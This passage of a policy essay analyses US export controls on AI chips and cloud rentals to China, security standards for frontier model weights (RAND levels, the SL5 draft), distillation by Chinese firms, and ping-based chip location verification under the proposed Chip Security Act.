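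If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, it will also permit more over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Lowering it would restrict more of this work but would also cover many small customers, and somebody would have to check each one.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. Its power over rentals still comes from its power over the chips. BIS therefore has strong leverage over a data centre that needs more Nvidia servers to expand, but less over one that already has all the chips it wants, because the threat of future export restrictions may matter little to it.

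The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the export rules. BIS could then require a licence for a rental even if nobody ships or transfers a chip.

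The difference matters most for data centres inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it normally does not cover a chip that an American company buys and keeps in Texas. Tang and Tran describe the Act as bringing some foreign use of US-hosted computing within export-control authority. Without the Act, BIS can restrict a Chinese company's use of American chips in Malaysia more easily than in Texas.

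A statute would also help BIS in court. Morrison Foerster thinks the agency's claims about earlier rentals are open to challenge, and a company fighting the rule could argue that Congress never gave BIS power over computing services. The House vote might even help that company, since members presumably thought existing law left something out, though the lawmakers who call the bill a clarification would disagree.

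But the Act wouldn't prohibit any rental by itself, since BIS would still have to write rules under it. It also wouldn't reveal who is behind a shell company or stop a later administration from suspending the restrictions, as BIS did with the Affiliates Rule. The bill has a Senate companion, S. 3519, according to CM Trade Law, but hasn't become law. It would have done more in January, when nothing restricted renting, than it would now that the November rule covers the big overseas deals. It still seems worth passing, mainly to cover data centres in the United States and reduce the legal risk.

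### Where the demand goes next

The weakest-link rule predicts that customers who can no longer rent will move to the next cheapest route. In the few weeks of evidence so far, the clearest effect has been on the supply of new chips. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told specialist cloud firms they won't supply any if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes the suspension as temporary.

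The sellers have been much stricter than the law, which allows up to 12 million TPP per data centre without this licence. Their caution makes commercial sense because a seller can't easily see how a data centre divides its chips among customers, and can sell to someone else while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, sellers will have more reason to accept buyers they now refuse.

The data centres have until 17 February to get licences for existing rentals, so many Chinese customers are probably still using the chips they used in October. The first real test of displacement will come when those services end or BIS licenses them.

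Some customers began looking for alternatives before BIS acted. At the start of November, Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). By 12 November, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to three people cited in *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

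Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, may be an early example of displacement. A White House adviser said in the summer that it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. In early November it was reportedly looking for chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Four days later, Bloomberg reported on documents describing a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If they are genuine, the deal covered 256 chips and about 14 million TPP, slightly more than the new threshold. The reports don't establish that Moonshot lost access in one place before trying the next, and a growing company might simply want chips everywhere.

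The search in Europe suggests why BIS made the data-centre rule worldwide. If the rule had covered only Southeast Asia, large customers could easily have moved to data centres in Norway or Spain. With that option restricted too, they have to consider routes that are more expensive, more limited or illegal.

**Smaller clusters** can meet the needs of a start-up or a university group, but they can't easily replace the big deals. Supplying the 1.03 million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent would take about 1,360 unconnected sites, each just below the threshold, whereas The New York Times counted 85 large data centres in the four Southeast Asian countries. Training one large model also requires chips in close communication, and BIS would count sites linked in that way together.

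**Hidden ownership** is the most worrying possibility because a concealed customer could keep using a large cluster. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" (rule quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nobody has published an estimate of how much renting already happens through intermediaries, though most renting didn't need them while it was legal. An increase would be hard to see from outside because the chips would still be at their documented locations.

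**Smuggling.** Black-market prices are consistent with some buyers switching from rented to smuggled chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price of B300 hardware at $2.8 million on 9 November, and later reports went as high as $3.4 million. But prices had already more than doubled between April and October, so the new rule can't explain most of the rise. Smugglers would also struggle to meet the demand. Replacing half of the rented computing would take about 515,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled in 2025. That is about 19,000 B300 servers, which would cost $47 billion at October's prices.

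Some companies can use workstation graphics cards that are slow enough to export legally. Downing reports that these cards were also running short in early November.

**Domestic chips** are the route most likely to grow over several years. But Huawei would need more than a year to replace all the rented computing, and its chips already have buyers.

For the next year, then, a large part of the lost computing probably won't be replaced. Suppose the rule ends 60% of Chinese renting and other routes replace a third of what is lost. Chinese users would have about 410,000 fewer H100-equivalents, or 85% of Epoch AI's median estimate for a year's smuggling. The 60% and one-third figures are assumptions, but under them even a rule with large gaps could reduce Chinese computing more than a very successful campaign against smugglers. If hidden customers kept most of the capacity, the reduction would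 be far smaller.

### The costs for everyone else

Singapore and its neighbours have a reasonable complaint about the licence requirement. The New York Times found that at least 29 of the region's 85 large data centres have Chinese owners or customers. As many as 56 may have no such connection, yet many of their owners will need licences. The exemption for US companies also distorts competition. An American cloud firm in Singapore can get chips if it does some reporting, while a Singaporean rival must wait for a licence from BIS, even if both serve the same bank.

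Wong (2026) argues in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets* that investors in the region's data centres could be left with buildings they can't use profitably. Some of them took a political risk, since Chinese internet companies had spent two years building data centres there and Congress had been debating cloud access since 2024. It is fair to say that a lender who financed a site for ByteDance accepted this risk, but much less fair to say so of one who financed a site for local hospitals.

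Cloud firms had already objected to Nvidia's milder 51% requirement. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business". The new restrictions should hurt more, though chip owners can recover part of the loss by renting to other customers. The dip in rental prices after the rule suggests that they will have to accept somewhat lower prices. A cloud firm that has borrowed to buy chips and can't receive the rest of its order has a worse problem, because it still has to pay interest while its data centre is half filled.

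Lawyers object to how BIS made the rule as well as to what is in it. The 132-page rule took effect without prior notice and comment, and companies must now decide whether their sites are "linked" and how far to trace a customer's ownership. Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January. BIS had good reason to act quickly, since Chinese companies were already hurrying to reserve capacity and a long consultation would have given them months to do it. But it had been studying the issue since at least August, so it could have settled more of the definitions beforehand.

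The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officers who must interpret the rule and answer companies' questions may therefore have had little part in drafting it.

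They also have very little time. The average licence took 62 days in 2025, before BIS had to handle these cases. At that speed, a data centre that wants an answer by 17 February must apply by 17 December, 28 days after the rule takes effect. The new applications are likely to take longer than average, because officers have to understand the customers and their owners as well as the chip, and BIS has fewer licensing officers than in 2024.

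If BIS takes six months to decide whether a data centre may serve ByteDance, ByteDance can't count on the chips in the meantime, which is roughly what the government wants, but the same delay in approving servers for a Malaysian bank harms an ally's business for no benefit. Extra licensing officers would therefore mostly reduce the rule's harm to lawful customers, while extra investigators would mostly make it harder to evade. BIS could also shorten the queue without hiring anyone by approving established buyers in the five countries for a year at a time, provided they accept audits and report their large customers.

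## Hardening the protection of model weights

Closing the rental route leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, but they could run a stolen American model on whatever chips they still had. The case for spending more on weight security is that a single theft gives the thief the result of a whole training programme, that the laboratory can never recover the stolen copy, and that current protection probably wouldn't stop a determined state.

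RAND made this case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the five-level security scale. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights can produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) for less than half a cent. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

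RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a foreign intelligence service.

### Why stolen weights differ from smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are useful in any quantity, but half of a model's weights are worth almost nothing, because the model won't work properly without the rest. A thief who copies all the weights can run as many copies of the model as there are chips for. Weight security therefore has to stop every attempt to steal the full set until the model is out of date.

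That makes weights closer to a true weakest-link problem than chips are. RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery, and warns that extra spending against one category doesn't make up for gaps in another. In an invented example, a state has ten independent ways to steal a model and tries them all. One has a 30% chance of success over a year, and the other nine have a 3% chance each.

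| Laboratory's action | Chance of theft within a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Close one of the 3% routes | 45% |
| Halve the chance on the 30% route | 35% |
| Close the 30% route | 24% |
| Close the 30% route and halve the chance on the other nine | 13% |

The weakest-link rule identifies the right first repair, but closing the worst route still leaves a 24% chance of theft, which the laboratory can reduce only through many smaller repairs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reaches much the same conclusion in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its goals. The company calls security "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and infers that it must get many small things right.

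A real laboratory doesn't know these percentages. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A laboratory's record of past incidents is therefore a poor guide to its weakest route, so the laboratory has to hire skilled people to find that route by attacking its systems.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

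| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Fewer people with access, narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
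| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the attacker gives to stealing the model. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and its fifth covers the few that such a state prioritizes most. A laboratory's required level can therefore rise because its model has become more valuable, even if its potential attackers haven't changed.

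Output limits are one reason the higher levels are hard to combine with an ordinary business. If the machines that hold a one-terabyte model can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying it out takes about three years. But a chatbot that sends a million people ten tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, needs 40 megabytes a second, which is enough to copy the model in about seven hours. Output limits therefore seem to suit a research model much better than a popular product. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

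The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, was a strategic next step. They expected it to greatly improve security, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore a compromise among informed opinions. Nobody has shown that a laboratory that completes the SL4 list will stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

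### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 security standard, which it describes as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". That is close to the target of SL3, though the two standards aren't identical. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims for high protection against most attackers but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

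Less public evidence is available about its competitors. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the published commitments of two of them. It found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Either company may do more than it promised, and both may have improved since then. Still, the public evidence suggests protection around SL2 or SL3, and no leading laboratory has shown that it meets SL4.

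Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but it means that buyers, legislators and rival laboratories have to take much of the company's security on trust.

The required level of security may soon rise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly reach that point in early 2027, but the target date for its main programme of security repairs is 1 July 2027. It expects to meet most of its goals in time, which matters because later repairs would not protect a model that had already been stolen.

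There seems to be no public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the closest known case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that weights are safe, since a skilled theft leaves little trace and a laboratory that found one might keep it quiet. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legislation that would class any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would add little burden and at least improve the evidence.

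### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had met its ASL-3 standard at "reasonable costs", but warned that higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. There is no good public estimate of what SL4 would cost.

More is known about SL5, thanks to a task force of laboratory engineers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. A laboratory that trains one model across several sites might have to courier updates between them once a day, and Thiergart and colleagues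 concede that such training may not be feasible.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The early work is on things that take a long time to obtain, such as secure buildings and better chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the memory protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial chip makers don't design their products to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

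IFP proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, followed by government-owned SL5 data centres that would need "tens of billions in funding". Much of that money would presumably buy ordinary buildings and computing equipment, so the security alone would cost less. IFP would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, which seems sensible because many design questions are still open.

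Anthropic has already had to choose between improving its existing controls and building a new one. In May 2026 it delayed a project on isolated networks and moved the staff to general repairs, because it expected the repairs to do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and run workloads on it to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, though it had done little on physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

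That order broadly follows RAND's advice to complete one level before investing in the next, but to start early on anything that takes years. The delay set Anthropic back only four and a half months on the first phase. A laboratory that put off ordering secure chips until it had finished every SL3 repair could lose years.

### Who pays

A laboratory pays for its own security but bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the laboratory $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion, and a $300 million measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the laboratory $100 million on average, so the laboratory won't buy it. It would save the country as a whole $1 billion on average, more than three times its cost.

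Laboratories have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, especially from competitors who would sell a copy. That reason is weaker where the public danger may be greatest. Anthropic argued in its July 2026 position on open-weight models that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. A laboratory would lose hardly any customers if its model were stolen and used only by those services.

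Competition makes the problem worse. A laboratory that gives up 10% of its research pace for security loses more than a month of progress each year, and its lead over a rival may be only a few months. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to adequate protection whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and SL4 is in the second group. Anthropic is being honest about a collective-action problem, but as a result nobody has promised SL4.

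A common security requirement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of protecting model weights well. It would also stop a thief from choosing the laboratory with the weakest protection, which matters when several have models of similar quality. Government help with staff vetting or chip design would benefit all the laboratories.

The US export control on weights, 4E091, wasn't a substitute for such a requirement. It covered closed models above a threshold of training computation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed companies from a list of favoured countries to store controlled weights in many other places without a licence if the building met certain security guidelines. Cloud companies that helped customers from other countries train such models had to ask whether the customer meant to export them.

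BIS said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, and it deleted 4E091 in November 2026. The storage condition was the useful part, since a badly protected copy abroad can undo good security at home. But it didn't apply to weights that stayed in the United States, where laboratories presumably keep most of their copies. A replacement would do more good if it set a security standard for the model wherever the laboratory stored it.

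### Ways to catch up without stealing the weights

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on that model's answers (distillation). On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

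Even SL5 protection for the weights wouldn't stop distillation if the laboratory still sold access to the model, because distillation uses the answers the laboratory sells. Blocking suspicious accounts helps, but the accounts can look fairly ordinary. Lawfare cites Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily send. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to a harder case, in which the rival buys other people's conversations with the model and needs no account.

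Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI progress. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been more dismissive in April. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports him saying that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities. Both could be right, since a company might depend heavily on a method that gives it an inferior model.

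The amount of copied data doesn't settle the question, because developers typically use such data late in training, when a small amount can change a model's behaviour a great deal. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Comparing the same model trained with and without the copied answers would give better evidence.

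The case for weight security is weaker whether distillation explains most of rivals' progress or little of it. Rivals can get much of a model's value through its public service if distillation explains most of their progress, and they can build good models by themselves if it explains little. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed ones.

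A rival can also steal the methods and train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain a laboratory's technical know-how and notes that a brief conversation can convey some of it. An output limit can't stop an engineer from passing on ideas from memory. But a rival that steals methods still needs chips to train its model, so chip controls restrict this route more than they restrict the use of stolen weights.

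### What a stolen model is worth

The value of a theft depends on how long the model stays ahead and how many chips the thief can run it on. As a rough formula,

V = L × N × v

where L is the number of months before the rival could get an equally good model some other way, N is the number of H100-equivalents it uses to run the stolen one, and v is the extra value per chip per month from running the better model. With an invented v of $300, the results are:

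| H100-equivalents available | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $9 million | $18 million | $36 million |
| 100,000 | $90 million | $180 million | $360 million |
| 1 million | $900 million | $1.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

The bottom row would require more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users have. Distillation lowers the figures further. If it lets the rival recover 60% of a six-month lead, stealing the weights gains it only the remaining 2.4 months, and the $180 million in the middle of the table falls to $72 million.

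On these numbers, a $1 billion operation would pay for itself commercially only with a million chips and a lead of more than three months. That doesn't make theft unlikely. RAND points out that once a state has built its tools and networks, another operation costs far less than developing them did. States also steal for military reasons, and the formula leaves out the value of uses that need only a few copies. Chip controls can do little to prevent such uses, so preventing them depends on weight security.

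The same gap matters for the cost of SL5. Suppose the secure data centres cost $30 billion, last ten years and lower the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points. The country then pays $3 billion a year, which is worthwhile only if a theft would do at least $7.5 billion of harm. If only a fifth of the spending is for security, the break-even figure falls to $1.5 billion. The $7.5 billion figure is higher than any in the table, so the argument for SL5 rests mainly on strategic harm unless the extra cost of security is modest.

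Chip controls affect the formula in two ways. They reduce N, which makes a stolen model less useful. But they also slow the rival's own training, which lengthens L and gives it more reason to steal. Suppose the lead is four months without chip controls and eight months with them, and a theft at the start would wipe it out. The expected lead is then:

| | 50% chance of theft | 10% chance of theft |
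|---|---|---|
| Without chip controls | 2 months | 3.6 months |
| With chip controls | 4 months | 7.2 months |

Chip controls alone add 2 months and better weight security alone adds 1.6, but together they add 5.2. A government that spends heavily to slow Chinese training but leaves the weights at SL3 therefore risks losing much of the benefit.

Initial spending on SL4 and SL5 should probably go to protecting models that laboratories haven't released. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so theft is worth more to them, and the lead is likely to be longest for these models. Unreleased models also serve fewer people, which makes isolation and output limits less burdensome. Thiergart and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a laboratory is close to automating its own research and using its best model internally earns more than serving customers with it.

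## Building controls into chips

Recent AI chips already help protect model weights. They have a protected area for confidential computing, called a trusted execution environment, which also holds a secret key that the chip can use to prove its identity. A laboratory can therefore check that it is loading its weights onto genuine hardware. An export official could use the same proof to check that a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia.

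Location checks are the hardware-enabled mechanism closest to wide use. Chips that need permission to keep working would require more secure firmware, and chips that block certain jobs would require new hardware. The dates below are rough estimates based on the development times and legal deadlines described later.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it needs | Earliest wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
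| Location check | Shows roughly where a chip is | A firmware update and a network of trusted servers | 2027 or 2028 |
| Operating licence | Slows or stops a chip whose permission has expired | Firmware that the owner can't replace, and an authority to issue permissions | No firm date |
| Use limits | Block some jobs, such as very large training runs | New chips in tamper-resistant packaging | 2030 or later |

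### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification finds the greatest distance a chip could be from a trusted server. It works like this:

1. The trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
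4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie within the maximum distance of every one of them.

If t is the time there and back and c is the speed of light, the distance d can't be more than

d = c × t / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

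The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't answer a landmark in Singapore in less than about 13 milliseconds. If the answer arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark and so can't be on Hainan.

The chip also takes time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds and the landmark does not subtract this time, the calculated maximum distance is 600 km too large. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time in which that model of chip could sign, because subtracting more could make a distant chip appear close.

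The signature matters because ordinary internet geolocation is easier to fool. In *Internet Location Verification*, Abdou (2018) showed that a user can shorten the measured delay as well as lengthen it. If the reply is predictable, for example, the user can send it before the question arrives. A chip that has to sign a random number can't reply early because it must receive the number first.

In its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged this approach much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export enforcement. Officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, and they can send an inspector to find the building.

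### How a smuggler could respond

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but the delay only makes the chip seem farther away. A smuggler in Shenzhen therefore can't use delay to make a chip appear to be in Singapore, but can make its location too vague to be useful.

Borders are another difficulty. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, by Mark Dalton, points out that smugglers could keep chips in areas where the estimate is ambiguous. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there that gets a reply in 2 milliseconds can't rule out a data centre on the Chinese side of the border. More landmarks would narrow the area, but a margin of a few tens of kilometres would still be too wide to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, if BIS needed to.

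A smuggler's simplest response to a location check is to disconnect the chips. A data centre in China can run smuggled chips without letting a landmark server reach them, and a basic check won't stop them from working. But the smuggler loses secrecy, because the chips no longer respond from where they should be. That might lead BIS to the front company that bought them before the company can order more.

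A more sophisticated smuggler could extract a chip's secret key and put it in a small device in Malaysia that would respond in the chip's place. This is difficult, but the markup on smuggled chips could pay for it. In October a smuggled B300 server cost about $2 million more in Shenzhen than its US list price, or nearly $250,000 more per chip. If a specialist could extract keys for $50,000 each, a smuggler might pay that to keep a good front company in business.

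### Pinging compared with inspection

The most thorough public assessment of ways to locate AI chips is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged these methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

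Only pinging and physical inspection met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the other methods fall short on security and that some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. For example, a smuggler could use AI to fake video footage, according to Avellar's 2026 IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

Physical inspectors can also be deceived. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies showing inspectors non-working replica servers while the real ones are elsewhere. Pinging would catch this, as well as the copied serial numbers that Gregory Allen told Congress about, because a label or an empty case can't produce the chip's signature.

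CSET's companion cost-benefit analysis compares inspections and pinging by how many diverted chips each would find per dollar. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections didn't beat pinging in any of them. They recommend a pinging system, with a small number of inspections to follow up on what it finds.

This one-sided result makes sense because, once the landmarks exist, testing another thousand chips costs almost nothing, while each extra inspection takes roughly as much work as the last. BIS's budget request implies about $484,000 for each new enforcement position, and its officers abroad average about 65 checks a year, so a check costs roughly $7,400. A landmark could test chips every day, while visiting 2,000 data centres only once every three months would cost about $60 million a year and require 123 officers, nearly twice the 65 that BIS wants to have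 abroad in 2027.

There is less agreement about the cost of pinging. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET now calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The 2024 figure was an early estimate for a simple system, and it looks too low for a worldwide one. R Street Institute cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmarks, so $1 million would leave between $2,000 and about $26,000 per landmark for several years. That wouldn't cover much physical security or staff, even before paying for any work on the chips.

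The system could cost far more than $1 million and still be worthwhile. Suppose it cost $50 million a year, including firmware work and customers' time, and prevented 1% of smuggling. Both figures are invented, but at Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025, they work out to about $10,400 for each H100-equivalent stopped, less than the hardware cost in the Super Micro case. CSET expects location checks to deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise called the amount "unknowable".

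CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also warns that "significant shortcomings" limit the value of these methods and have received too little attention. For instance, chips can lose their connection to the landmarks, and some controlled chips have no trusted execution environment. I would treat the report as good evidence that pinging is better than mass inspection, but as weaker evidence that pinging would greatly reduce smuggling.

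### What a silent chip tells investigators

A chip that responds from China is an excellent lead, but smugglers will rarely let one respond. Most leads will come from chips that stop responding, which is ambiguous because chips break, data centres lose power, and, as Avellar notes, the method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Suppose exporters have a million tracked chips abroad. Smugglers have diverted and disconnected 10,000 of them, and 2% of the rest are silent for innocent reasons. Investigators could then start with 29,800 silent chips, about a third of them diverted, instead of the full million. They could narrow the search further by looking for patterns. Faults tend to affect scattered chips, so investigators would have good reason to visit a buyer if 200 of its servers went silent in the same week.

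BIS also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. A chip may pass from a server maker to a distributor, a reseller and a data centre, and each may assume that another is keeping track. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia having to report its own customers.

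None of this replaces the investigators who would follow up the leads.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of four House members introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026.

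The committee's version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose pinging, but it could also accept audits or company attestations. A separate rule would require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. A chip that stops responding would therefore have to be reported, after a reasonable time for repairs.

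Rehman compared the bill's deadlines with those in the May 2025 version and found that most had become longer.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Reports of failure or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
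| Enhanced mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the bill became law this month, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require basic checks and until about December 2030 to require anything more advanced, though it could act sooner.

Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a data centre might know when to expect one. Commerce could fix that by inspecting at random times. A larger weakness is that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require one. Without that record, a landmark might show that a chip is in India, but nobody would know whether it should be there.

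The bill does less than some of its critics fear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that neither the bill nor delay-based checking requires a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill does not permit government surveillance and that location software would not reveal what a chip is computing.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the Act and two other chip measures to the bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Tim Scott's endorsement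 of the chip measures, which Political Wire relayed on 3 December, removed an important obstacle. As of 5 December, the Act was not yet law, and negotiators could still change its wording.

### Feasibility, security and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of his MIT Technology Review interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

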